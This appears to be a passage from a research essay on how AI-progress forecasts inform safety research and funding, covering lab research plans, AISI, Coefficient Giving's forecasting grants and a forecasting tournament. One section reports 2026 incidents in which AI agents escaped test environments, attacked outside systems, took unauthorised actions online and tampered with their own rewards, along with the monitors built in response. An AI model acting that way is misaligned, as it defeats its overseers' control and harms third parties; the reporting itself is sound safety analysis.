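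Newer models do better without special training, at least on small experiments. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models could predict the effects of 269 proposed changes on the scores of machine learning programs. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions captured about half of the variation in results (R² = 0.49).

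All five models underestimated large effects. When a change had a benefit two standard deviations above zero, even Opus 5.5 typically predicted only 1.2. This matters to a funder looking for the rare project that is far better than the rest. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task, with an R² for Opus 5.5 of 0.94 for spotting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. Under a simple statistical model, picking the idea Opus 5.5 ranked highest would yield about 70% of the gain from picking the best one.

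Language models can also predict research results outside computing. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) found that models beat specialists at predicting experimental findings, and that both models and specialists were more often right when they were confident. A funder could take confident predictions seriously and pay for a pilot study where the predictor is unsure.

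These findings apply best to safety research that resembles the tests. Wen and colleagues included jailbreaking methods, and alignment was one of the five topics in their comparison with experts. A funder choosing between two methods of blocking jailbreaks could reasonably consult a model if there is an agreed benchmark. The funder has much less reason to trust a model's prediction about whether interpretability will prevent a catastrophe, because no benchmark measures that and the relevant systems may not exist yet.

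The experts' poor results should also somewhat lower confidence in the 2025 survey. Its respondents were told to expect to spend about ten minutes per category, or roughly one to three minutes per area, which is less than Wen and colleagues' experts spent on a single pair. Judging a whole area could be easier than judging one method, since luck tends to average out over many projects. It could also be harder, since researchers rarely find out whether they were right about an area and so have little chance to improve.

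Testing these judgements would require recording predictions before the results are known. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) does this with AI models in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, hiding each experiment's outcome until the model has made its prediction. Two Claude models refused on safety grounds in most of their runs, so it may be hard to get predictions from them about topics such as biological weapons research.

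Funders could set up something similar with their own grants. O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents which indicators would best show progress in each area. Forecasters could give probabilities for such indicators with and without the extra $10 million, which would turn the tractability ratings into conditional forecasts that someone could score two years later.

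## Research plans of AI developers and government institutes

The experts in those surveys rated research areas without saying when, or in what form, they expected advanced AI to arrive, so readers cannot tell how much the ratings depended on forecasts. An organisation can state both expectations in a published research plan, and Google DeepMind has done so in unusual detail. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out five assumptions about AI progress, the evidence for each and what each means for the company's research.

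### Google DeepMind's assumptions

Shah and colleagues focus on harms so severe that the response cannot wait for the first case. Research on such harms has to start before there is clear evidence about them, and some of it will turn out to be unnecessary. They therefore work now on risks from AI abilities they can foresee, and leave more speculative risks until they know more. To sort risks this way, they need a forecast of how AI will develop.

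Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume that developers will keep using the current paradigm, in which systems improve through learning and search, with more computing power, more data and more efficient algorithms. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. Shah and colleagues cite an analysis which found that supplies of electricity, chips and data could support a training run in 2030 that uses 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's did. Systems that learn need a signal that indicates which actions are good, and people can't reliably provide it for actions they don't understand. DeepMind therefore prioritizes "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge AI, for example through debate between two copies of a model.

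Shah and colleagues also write that if this assumption were wrong because progress stalled, much of their research would become less relevant, but so would the dangers it addresses. If it were wrong because developers switched to a different kind of AI, the researchers would have to rethink their approach from the start.

Another assumption is that AI won't stop improving when it reaches human level. The best chess program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, against a human record of 2882, and AI already predicts protein structures better than any scientist. Shah and colleagues found no principled reason why progress would stop at the level of the most capable people. They conclude that human reviewers won't be enough, and that AI will eventually have to do most of the intellectual work in AI safety.

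They also think AI might accelerate its own development, and borrow a growth model from economics to show how. If AI does all the research on AI software and has a fixed amount of computing power, then:

growth rate of software efficiency = constant × efficiency^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Each improvement makes the next one come faster if λ is larger than β, and growth slows down if it is smaller. The best data are from computer chess, where the ratio of λ to β was about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so it was not significantly below 1. The median estimates for the other areas of software studied were above 1, but also not significantly. Economists disagree about the wider effects, and some expect AI to add very little to growth over the next decade. Shah and colleagues conclude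 only that runaway progress is plausible. They therefore want AI to take on more safety work, since people might otherwise have too little time to react.

Their remaining assumption about progress is that general abilities won't jump suddenly as computing power, data and research effort increase. Large jumps are rare in the history of technology. Researchers have predicted overall benchmark scores to within 20 percentage points when computing power rises tenfold. On individual tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to over 90% accuracy in one step. If progress is this smooth, DeepMind can test its methods as models improve and needs to plan only for the next several increases in scale.

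Even smooth progress could be fast if AI does the research. Several increases in scale could then happen within months, and risks that DeepMind has put off addressing could arrive soon afterwards. Shah and colleagues reply that, for the foreseeable future, AI should speed up safety research at a similar rate to capabilities research, because both involve tasks such as writing code for experiments. The EA Forum forecast described earlier predicts that most capabilities research will speed up before safety research does. If that forecast is right, waiting to address these risks is more dangerous than smooth progress would suggest.

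DeepMind's plan puts off work on "goal drift", in which a model learns so much while it is being used that its goals change. In 2025 Shah and colleagues thought models were too poor at this kind of learning for the risk to be urgent, and cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original puzzles, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). This weakens one of DeepMind's reasons for waiting, although solving puzzles doesn't show that a model's goals will drift. The plan calls for continued monitoring of models' ability to learn during use but doesn't set a score that would prompt a review.

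### From uncertain timelines to an "anytime" approach

The assumption that nobody knows when AGI will arrive has the most direct effect on DeepMind's choice of research. Shah and colleagues consider a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They cite forecasts that differ by decades and have often changed. In 2020, for example, Cotra gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI, then moved it to 2040 two years later. They also cite a review of 95 older predictions, which found that experts contradicted each other and that their forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts.

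They draw one forecast from this, that it is "plausible" that powerful AI will be developed by 2030. Because that would leave little time, they want an "anytime" approach, one the company could put in place quickly if necessary. They therefore focus on safeguards that "can easily be applied to the current ML pipeline", the existing process for building machine learning models.

Shah and colleagues leave more fundamental research out of the company's main approach because it takes longer to produce benefits. They name agent foundations, the science of deep learning (why neural networks learn what they do) and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a system meets a specification. They think this work could bring greater safety and is worth funding.

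The argument depends only on the early end of the range of forecasts. If the experts' median moved from 2035 to 2045, DeepMind would still need safeguards it could use in 2030, as long as arrival by then remained plausible. The plan is therefore less sensitive to disagreements among forecasters, but funders can also learn less from it, since "plausible" could mean 5% or 50%.

Shah and colleagues derive the anytime approach from the assumption that the current paradigm will continue, as well as from uncertain timelines, which would not justify it alone. The approach is therefore robust to uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive but, like other work tied to today's designs, much less robust to uncertainty about what type of AI it will be.

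DeepMind also has a reason for the choice that has little to do with forecasts. Its models are already in use and need safeguards that fit the way it trains them. It would probably want most of this research even if it were sure that AGI was 20 years away. Shah and colleagues also say they favour areas that already have empirical support, which would count against theoretical research on any timeline.

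### OpenAI's two programmes

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a programme to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within four years. It promised the programme 20% of the computing power it had already secured. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade. It was similarly unsure how fast AI would progress, so it chose the harder problem of aligning superintelligence over that of aligning AGI, whereas DeepMind's plan leaves superintelligence for later. OpenAI planned to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability and have it work on alignment.

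The programme lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike said publicly that safety had come second to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Many people's timelines had shortened since the programme began, so it probably did not end because superintelligence seemed further away. OpenAI had stated a forecast and explicitly linked a research priority to it, but other priorities still prevailed within the company.

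Automated research remains central to OpenAI's plans, and *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for "an automated AI researcher". The company says it is pursuing this "in part because automated research could help us solve alignment". That reason concerns what the system could do once it exists, so it would support a target of 2027 or 2030 equally well. OpenAI does not derive the date from a forecast of when safety research will be needed. It also warns that alignment and safety may not keep pace with AI's abilities. Shah and colleagues agree that AI should do alignment research when it can, but they treat this as a way to speed up their agenda rather than as its main aim.

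### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's public Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out the company's safety goals. Anthropic considers it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-level research teams. It is most concerned about fields such as weapons development and AI itself. The company expects to have accomplished most of the goals it lists by that point. The forecast therefore works as a deadline, which links it to priorities more directly than in OpenAI's plan.

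Some of Anthropic's goals fit the deadline. By 1 January 2027 it wants to have central records of all its critical AI development, with AI checking them for sabotage and theft, and automated investigations of people who misuse its models. But its largest security goal, a long list of improvements across the company, has a target of 1 July 2027, which could be several months too late if the earliest date in the forecast is right. Anthropic does not name this goal among those it expects to complete before research becomes automated.

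Anthropic stated how confident it was of reaching its goals, which makes the goals rough forecasts of whether the work would succeed. Its *Previous goals* records what happened to the goals it has since completed or withdrawn.

| Goal | Target | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | High | Finished 29 March 2026 |
| Automated search for jailbreaks, at least as good as paid outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Finished 6 October 2026 |
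| Systematic checks of Claude's training and behaviour against its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Moderate, with high confidence in some parts | Partly achieved, withdrawn 19 October 2026 |

Anthropic's jailbreak goal shows how a company can make a forecast about its own research checkable. Anthropic said in advance that it would compare its findings with those of outside testers. It later compared its automated system with the testers on eight questions and three generations of safeguards. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations, and took one or two days where the testers had taken weeks or months. But Anthropic graded the results itself, and a handful of goals with confidence levels stated in words is too few to show whether the company judges its own research well.

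Anthropic's revision of another goal comes closest to a documented case of a forecast affecting a research choice. The company had planned to study by 15 May 2026 what it would cost to move its main work onto isolated computer networks. In early May it moved the deadline to 30 September and put the people and resources into broader security improvements, which it expected to bring greater safety benefits. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible "inside the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed". The models of leverage would predict this shift from a slow project to one that could help sooner if a developer expects powerful AI to arrive early.

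By October the outlook for the slow project had improved. Anthropic had built prototypes and planned to run some of its models in isolated environments in the near future. This was much less than moving all its research onto isolated networks, but part of the idea turned out to be usable sooner than the company had feared. The first phase took few enough resources to continue, and what Anthropic learned from it changed the company's view.

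Other changes to the Roadmap had different causes. Anthropic withdrew the goal on Claude's principles partly because a new check on training data had found nothing that existing reviews missed. It added a goal to propose, by 15 January 2027, ways for governments to influence the pace of AI development. It justified this goal with a forecast that automated research could make AI advance faster than safety measures or governments can respond, but did not say when this might happen.

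### The UK AI Security Institute's criteria

*Our Research Agenda*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released in May 2025, lists the criteria the institute uses to choose research, without giving a date for AGI. The institute looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially if the most advanced AI makes them much worse. It also considers whether a government-backed body is best placed to provide the solution. Using these criteria, it chose areas such as cyberattacks, crime and loss of control over AI. It scans the horizon for new risks, and was considering adding AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

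AISI uses foresight to choose what to test. Its team working on autonomous systems uses methods from the nuclear and aviation industries to identify how control over an AI system could fail. The researchers then work out which future abilities would defeat today's controls and build tests for those abilities. One benchmark has 50 tasks that measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. The team reasons that if a model has a particular ability, a particular safeguard is no longer enough. It can therefore choose a test without predicting when the ability will arrive, although it has to build the test before then.

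The institute's alignment team is more pessimistic and believes that "No known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI." AISI therefore drafts outline arguments that a system is safe, looks for the gaps in them, and tries to turn those gaps into problems that existing fields, such as theoretical computer science, can work on. This gives theory a larger role than it has in DeepMind's main approach. The two institutions have different jobs, and a government body can pay academics to work on problems before any product depends on solving them. AISI's *Our priority research areas* invites proposals either for preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions or for designing systems that don't attempt them, both of which would be worth funding on almost any timeline.

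In a March 2025 post, AISI gave a reason for urgency, writing that the gap between AI's abilities and the available safeguards "is growing fast". That supports doing more research on safeguards, but it doesn't help the institute choose between a safeguard that takes one year to develop and one that takes five.

### What moved resources in 2026

Incidents in the summer of 2026 tested how these organisations would act under pressure. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests, after someone had mistakenly left an outside evaluator's test environment connected to the internet. A few days later AISI reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of AISI's tests. In a more serious case in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts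 AI models.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused, for several weeks, riskier forms of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It built a monitor that can stop a model trying to escape from a test, and extended its checks to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents.

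According to the same post, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This was part of a security drive that began in early April, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented it as part of the response to the incidents. Researchers also moved to the drive from work on training new models, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer, before the incidents became public.

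Anthropic says its security team started the drive "having seen where agentic AI use was heading". This is a forecast only in a loose sense, because it has no date or probability to check. The company was also responding to existing conditions, as its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and its staff were using agents on a scale that older security methods could not handle. The shift of resources to broader security in May came a month into the drive, so the drive may explain that decision better than the forecast of powerful AI within one to two years does.

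The drive prepared Anthropic for attackers and for agents on its own systems, but by the company's account it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. The danger appeared in that gap, although Anthropic had already described both of the alignment failures it now suspects, including a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

The incidents also affected what Anthropic studied. Its researchers suspected that training tasks that reward cheating had contributed to the models' behaviour. To test this, they trained a model on 80 real training environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. In simulations, the new model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. The company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic had already been trying to remove such environments for months,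 so the incidents made an existing line of research more pressing.

Because of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models meant for release. On 7 August, the company found early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, a threshold its safety framework had set in advance. Within days, it responded by requiring staff to run Astra in more secure environments.

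The computing power that this freed did not go mainly to safety. In the following week, computing power for models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, while other models received 17.2% more, which OpenAI calculates made up for about 85% of the fall. On those figures, total use across the workloads it analysed fell by about 2%. A trigger can stop an activity without moving resources to the research that would make that activity safe, unless someone also decides where those resources should go.

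Incidents led to faster and more visible shifts in resources than any published forecast did. But visibility is a poor measure of influence here, because companies explain their decisions after something has gone wrong. The largest transfer of staff that Anthropic describes was based on its interpretation of a trend, and the press covered it only when a post about incidents mentioned it. Forecasts could be influencing other staffing decisions that companies have had no reason to explain.

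Learning from incidents also works only when people can recover from them. Shah and colleagues accept an "observe and mitigate" strategy for most risks but reject it for severe ones, because people may not get a second chance. The 2026 incidents were small enough for companies to correct their mistakes, so those incidents aren't evidence that reacting quickly would be enough for the dangers that forecasts are supposed to cover.

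### Developers forecasting their own products

A company that predicts its own progress has information that outsiders lack, such as how often its agents complete real research tasks. It also has reasons to bias the prediction, since an early date may attract investors and staff and a late one may calm regulators. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. DeepMind's plan has a weakness of this kind because its evidence includes AI developers' spending on computing power. That spending shows that developers believe in the current paradigm, but it is weaker evidence that they are right.

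People can easily mistake a company's target for a forecast. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports that in October 2025 OpenAI set out plans for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028. The Information called this a "very specific prediction". But a target is what a company is trying to achieve, and a company might set one it expects to miss in order to make its staff work faster. Anthropic openly uses its public dates as a "forcing function" to get departments to cooperate. A funder who treats such a date as the company's median forecast could plan for the wrong year.

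The developer can also influence whether it meets the date, because it can move staff to the project and often decides what counts as success. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had its research intern, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the previous six months, over half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. That fits the definition, but someone who expected an intern to need less help could reasonably say that OpenAI missed the target.

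Even an honest, independent forecast can alter what it predicts, a problem Sarma and colleagues discuss among the limitations of current methods. Suppose a company has a 60% chance of building an automated researcher on time if investors expect success and pay for more computing power, and a 40% chance if they don't. A public forecast of either 60% or 40% could then be accurate, because the higher number might persuade investors to pay and the lower one might put them off. A good forecasting record can't show which number the company should have published. Publishing both as conditional forecasts would at least show readers how much depends on the investment.

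Shah and colleagues expect the current AI paradigm to last, partly because companies have trained many people and bought a lot of equipment for it. Safety research can also help the paradigm last. If safety researchers concentrate on today's designs, a company considering a different one will find fewer safeguards ready for it, which gives the company another reason to stay with the current paradigm. The effect may be small, but it makes the forecast more likely to come true. Concentrating on today's designs also leaves the field less prepared if the forecast is wrong.

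A warning can prompt precautions that prevent the harm it predicts. If a company expects attacks, strengthens its security and then has a quiet year, outsiders can't easily tell whether the security worked or the company exaggerated the threat. A funder who treats every such year as a failed forecast will learn to ignore useful warnings.

### Inferring reasons from a published plan

When a forecast is given as a reason for a research plan, readers can test that reason by asking whether a different forecast would change the plan. DeepMind's plan would change if AGI by 2030 became implausible, and Shah and colleagues say that a new paradigm would force them to start again. OpenAI's argument for an automated researcher, by contrast, would be the same if its target date were two years later. This test shows whether the forecast supports the plan in the written argument, but it can't rule out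 that the forecast was used only symbolically.

Dated revisions are better evidence because they show what an organisation did when its circumstances changed. In its May 2026 entry, Anthropic names the project that lost resources, the work that gained them and when it thought powerful AI might arrive. But the company wrote this explanation itself, when its security drive was already under way. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that Anthropic can change its safety policy and the Roadmap at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company.

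Outsiders also see only part of the reasoning. AISI does not publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. Anthropic removes some details from the public Roadmap but gives the full version to its board and all full-time employees. Those employees could compare the stated reasons with the staffing decisions they saw. A project plan from before April would show whether the work on isolated networks was already losing staff before anyone mentioned a forecast.

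## Funders' use of forecasts and the dispute over its results

A foundation can record how forecasts affect its choices more easily than an AI company can, because it makes many separate grants and its staff write down the case for each. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has used forecasts to choose AI risk as a cause and has predicted how its grants will turn out. It has also paid other people to forecast, and in 2026 people argued publicly about whether such funding had achieved anything.

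### Coefficient Giving's own predictions

Timelines were part of the foundation's original case for working on AI. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran it, argued for making AI risk a priority partly because he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Cotra later moved her median date from 2052 to 2040 while working at the foundation. This gave the foundation no new reason to enter or leave the field, since both dates were compatible with Karnofsky's 10%.

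*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) examined how much the foundation should rely on forecasts of this kind. Muehlhauser studied past forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because many were too vague to grade. The foundation had therefore chosen a cause based partly on a type of forecast with no usable track record. That doesn't make the choice wrong, since building a track record would have taken decades.

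Predictions about grants are easier to check. Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* says the foundation began recording them in early 2016 to make explicit the predictions already implicit in its decisions. A staff member who recommends a grant can add predictions to the write-up, each with a probability and a date. For example, she might give an 80% chance that the foundation will want to renew the grant. After the grant is approved, the predictions go into a database, and she usually marks them true or false when the grant comes up for renewal.

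*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed the results. By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were due and 743 had been judged true or false. In most confidence ranges, events happened about as often as staff had predicted. The clearest exception was predictions made with more than 90% confidence, only slightly more than half of which came true. There were only eight of these, but if each had a 90% chance of coming true, there would be only about a 4% chance of so few doing so.

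Good calibration doesn't make a prediction useful. If half of all grants succeed, a grantmaker who gives every grant a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a good grant from a bad one. The Brier score also measures this second skill:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The foundation's staff scored 0.217, which breaks down roughly as follows:

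0.217 = 0.250 (always answering 50%) + 0.004 (poor calibration) − 0.037 (resolution)

Resolution measures how well the predictions separate events that happen from events that don't, and a perfect forecaster would have scored 0.25 on these events. A grantmaker who sorted events into two equal groups, "likely" and "unlikely", would score about 0.037 if 69% of the first group and 31% of the second came true. Prieto notes that staff made most predictions in seconds or minutes, and he was unsure whether better predictions would be worth the extra time.

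Longer-range predictions were no less accurate, perhaps because staff avoided long-range questions that seemed too hard to answer. Only 13% of predictions were about events four or more years away, so the results provide little evidence about predictions for research that takes a decade. Staff usually scored their own predictions, and 36% of those due had not yet been scored.

These records measure the predictions' accuracy but can't show whether the predictions changed any grants. Staff write the predictions while arguing for a grant, and the database includes only grants that the foundation approved. One reader suggested that staff might inflate their confidence to get a proposal approved, which could explain some of the errors in predictions made with more than 90% confidence. When the same reader asked how the predictions affected decisions, the person who replied was unsure but guessed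 that decision-makers treat them as one piece of evidence.

### The forecasting programme and its closure

The foundation has funded outside forecasting projects since 2015, and in February 2024 it made forecasting a separate programme. It announced the change in Coefficient Giving's *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (2024), writing that it was uncertain which types of project were most promising and planned to try several. According to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* page, the programme aims to produce more good forecasts on questions that matter to high-stakes decisions and to make sure that decision-makers take them into account. By November 2025 the page listed 31 grants worth over $44 million. Recipients included the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded.

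The programme, by then called the Forecasting Fund, stopped operating on 30 March 2026. Coefficient Giving says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Its notice gave no reason for the closure, which could reflect a loss of confidence in forecasting or an administrative merger. The continued grants don't show which. One commenter on the EA Forum thought the change would make forecasting grants more useful, because staff would presumably judge them by the same criteria as the other grants in each fund.

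### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best public example of forecasting research influencing a funder begins with a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the participants. They answered 172 questions, many about AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and climate change. Some questions would resolve within three years and others only after several decades. The organisers wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who were more accurate on the short-range questions tended to hold particular views about the long-range ones.

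The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts of extinction, so they paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. The table gives the median risk estimates and the probabilities that each group gave to AI results that later happened.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
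| Human extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI's actual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants had spent four months methodically weighing evidence. It is less puzzling if they had limited time and attention and looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, especially on questions so distant that nobody would ever prove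 them wrong. Consistent with this explanation, people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long term.

Participants offered more mundane explanations. One recalled waiting over a week for replies and forgetting his own reasoning in the meantime, and another doubted that written comment threads could handle such complicated subjects. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts also weren't representative, since 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common. The tournament therefore shows that this format failed to bring these people's views together, but it doesn't show that argument can't do so.

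By 2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress and overestimated progress in climate technology. Individual forecasters did no better than simply extending the current trend, although the median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. Short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with views about extinction, so a funder can't yet use these results to decide whether to believe the forecasters who put the risk at 0.38% or those who put it at 3%.

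### The call for better benchmarks

In November 2023 the foundation invited proposals for new benchmarks (Cotra, *Two New Requests for Proposals*, 2023). The institute's chief executive says the institute heard that two findings from the tournament played a role in the call's conception and launch. Participants expected models to reach near-perfect scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks did not explain why people disagreed about AI's effects.

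The foundation's text supports him on the second finding. Open Philanthropy argued that people with different starting intuitions draw very different conclusions from the existing evidence, and that debate rarely leads them to agree. Its example was the tournament, where the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 7.5% among the most worried third of participants and 0.01% among the least worried third, a 750-fold difference. Yet both groups expected the best models to score about 87% on MATH and 89% on MMLU by 2030, so reaching those scores would give neither group a reason to change its view of the risk.

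The foundation asked for benchmarks that tested AI agents on realistic tasks. It wanted some tasks to be so consequential that success would worry a sceptic and failure would reassure someone who expected a catastrophe. The hardest tasks had to take a human expert at least a few hours. The foundation also wanted scores to rise gradually as models improved, so that people would have some warning. The call closed in July 2024 after funding $25 million in grants.

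The tournament was only one influence on this decision. The foundation also mentioned the surprising progress of models such as GPT-4, outside criticism of existing benchmarks and conversations with AI researchers. Cotra, who drafted most of the text, had been forecasting AI progress for years. Ezra Karger, the tournament paper's lead author, was one of more than a dozen people outside the foundation who commented on a draft. The tournament probably gave the foundation a clearer argument and striking numbers, but a similar call could easily have gone ahead without it.

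AI reached high scores on these benchmarks sooner than either group expected. If the tournament did help, it did so by showing that the two groups agreed about the scores but disagreed about the danger. Their errors about the scores don't make that finding less informative.

New benchmarks may reduce disagreement less than the foundation hoped. It saw promise in one question from a follow-up study, on whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The worried group put the chance at 28.3% and the sceptics at 1%, so the answer would surprise one side. But *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the completed study, found that the best short-term question would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

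Even if forecasts influenced a grant, the grant may not have done good. Another EA Forum post complained that at least two of the benchmark grants went to professors who were also building more capable agents, including about $1 million for a software engineering benchmark at Princeton. Open Philanthropy had considered the risk that such benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI and judged that the benefits outweighed it.

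Open Philanthropy also cited the tournament as an example of the expert forecasting it wanted to fund through a smaller call on AI's real-world effects, and was particularly interested in forecasts conditional on benchmark results (*Request for Proposals*). That call closed after $2 million in grants. In 2025, Open Philanthropy opened a larger successor to the benchmarks call, with grants of up to $5 million each (*Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*).

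### The argument over what the money achieved

In 2026 a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction platform Manifold argued on the EA Forum that philanthropists should stop making forecasting a major target for grants. He estimated that donors and investors in the effective altruism community had spent nearly $100 million on it. He knew of no case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision about something that mattered, while for other causes he could point to results such as hens no longer living in cages and lives saved by malaria nets. He compared forecasting to cryptocurrency, saying that supporters of both start with a tool and then look for problems to solve with it.

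He also argued that if forecasts were really useful, most of the money would pay for teams answering important questions, whereas much of it had gone to platforms and software. He thought that funding risky projects in the hope of a few large successes was reasonable only if the funder stopped when the successes didn't come. He attributed the continued funding to culture, describing forecasting as an enjoyable game that lets people feel they are improving the world's judgement.

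The institute's chief executive replied that much of its influence was confidential. He said its work had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, and had reached senior US national security officials and research at government agencies. The examples he could cite publicly were the benchmarks call and citations in reports for policymakers. He compared the institute to think tanks and to data projects such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are spread across many users and hard to measure. Since governments and philanthropists spend billions on AI policy, he thought it reasonable to spend a very small share of that on understanding the questions better.

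He conceded that typical experts and superforecasters had underwhelmed him on AI progress, and that the institute had not yet identified which forecasters decision-makers should trust. The institute had also struggled to fit conditional forecasts to decision-makers' needs, and he was unsure whether forecasting research would prove useful enough. He was hopeful partly because AI systems might make good forecasts over 100 times cheaper, which would let officials ask exactly the questions they care about.

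Several people objected that his examples of influence didn't show a benefit. One thought the AI companies' safety policies were poor or ignored, so helping to write them was no achievement. The same person feared that the institute had made the policies worse, because superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at only 1%. (That figure was for extinction from any cause, and their figure for AI was lower.) The chief executive answered that the work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists largely agree. This answers the worry that superforecasters' scepticism about extinction had weakened the policies, but the agreement doesn't show that either group is right about biological and cyber risks.

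Another commenter pointed out that the reply relied mostly on arguments about AI, and concluded that funders should compare forecasting with other AI safety work, which is a higher standard. The chief executive broadly agreed and proposed treating "AI measurement" as a category of AI grants alongside technical research and governance.

Both sides had interests in the outcome and mostly said so. The critic pointed out that the chief executive's job depends on funders believing in forecasting. He said he would himself gain status if people thought forecasting useful, so he was arguing against his own interest, though he also wanted the money to go to other causes. Coefficient Giving also has an interest, because the institute shows its confidential cases mainly to its funders and has them judge the value, which means they are judging their own past grants.

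A contributor from the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, suggested gathering the unpublished cases and estimating what share of each organisation's spending the forecasts inform and how much they change it. She expected most interested organisations to do nothing substantive with forecasts. The critic distrusted any argument that multiplies a small percentage by a large number. The contributor replied that she meant a trackable share of spending, not a small chance of a huge success.

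value of forecasts = spending they inform × share of it they redirect × improvement per redirected dollar

Suppose, for illustration, that forecasts redirect 10% of the spending they inform, and that each redirected dollar does 20% more good. The gain is then worth 2% of that spending. According to a commenter, the Forecasting Fund gave out $15.9 million in 2025. At 2%, those grants would have to inform about $800 million of other spending to pay for themselves. That is possible if they affect government budgets, but much harder if they mainly affect philanthropy. The disagreement is therefore largely about three quantities that neither side has measured: how much spending forecasts inform, what share of it they redirect, and how much more good the redirected money does.

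### Records that could settle it

For the most useful record, a grantmaker would write down which proposals she intends to fund, and how much each should get, before anyone sees the forecast, then record her choices again after reading it. If the forecast changed her decisions (instrumental use), the two entries would differ. They would match if she only cited it to justify decisions she had already made (symbolic use). The record would miss conceptual use, in which a forecast changes how she thinks about a problem, because that may take years to affect grants.

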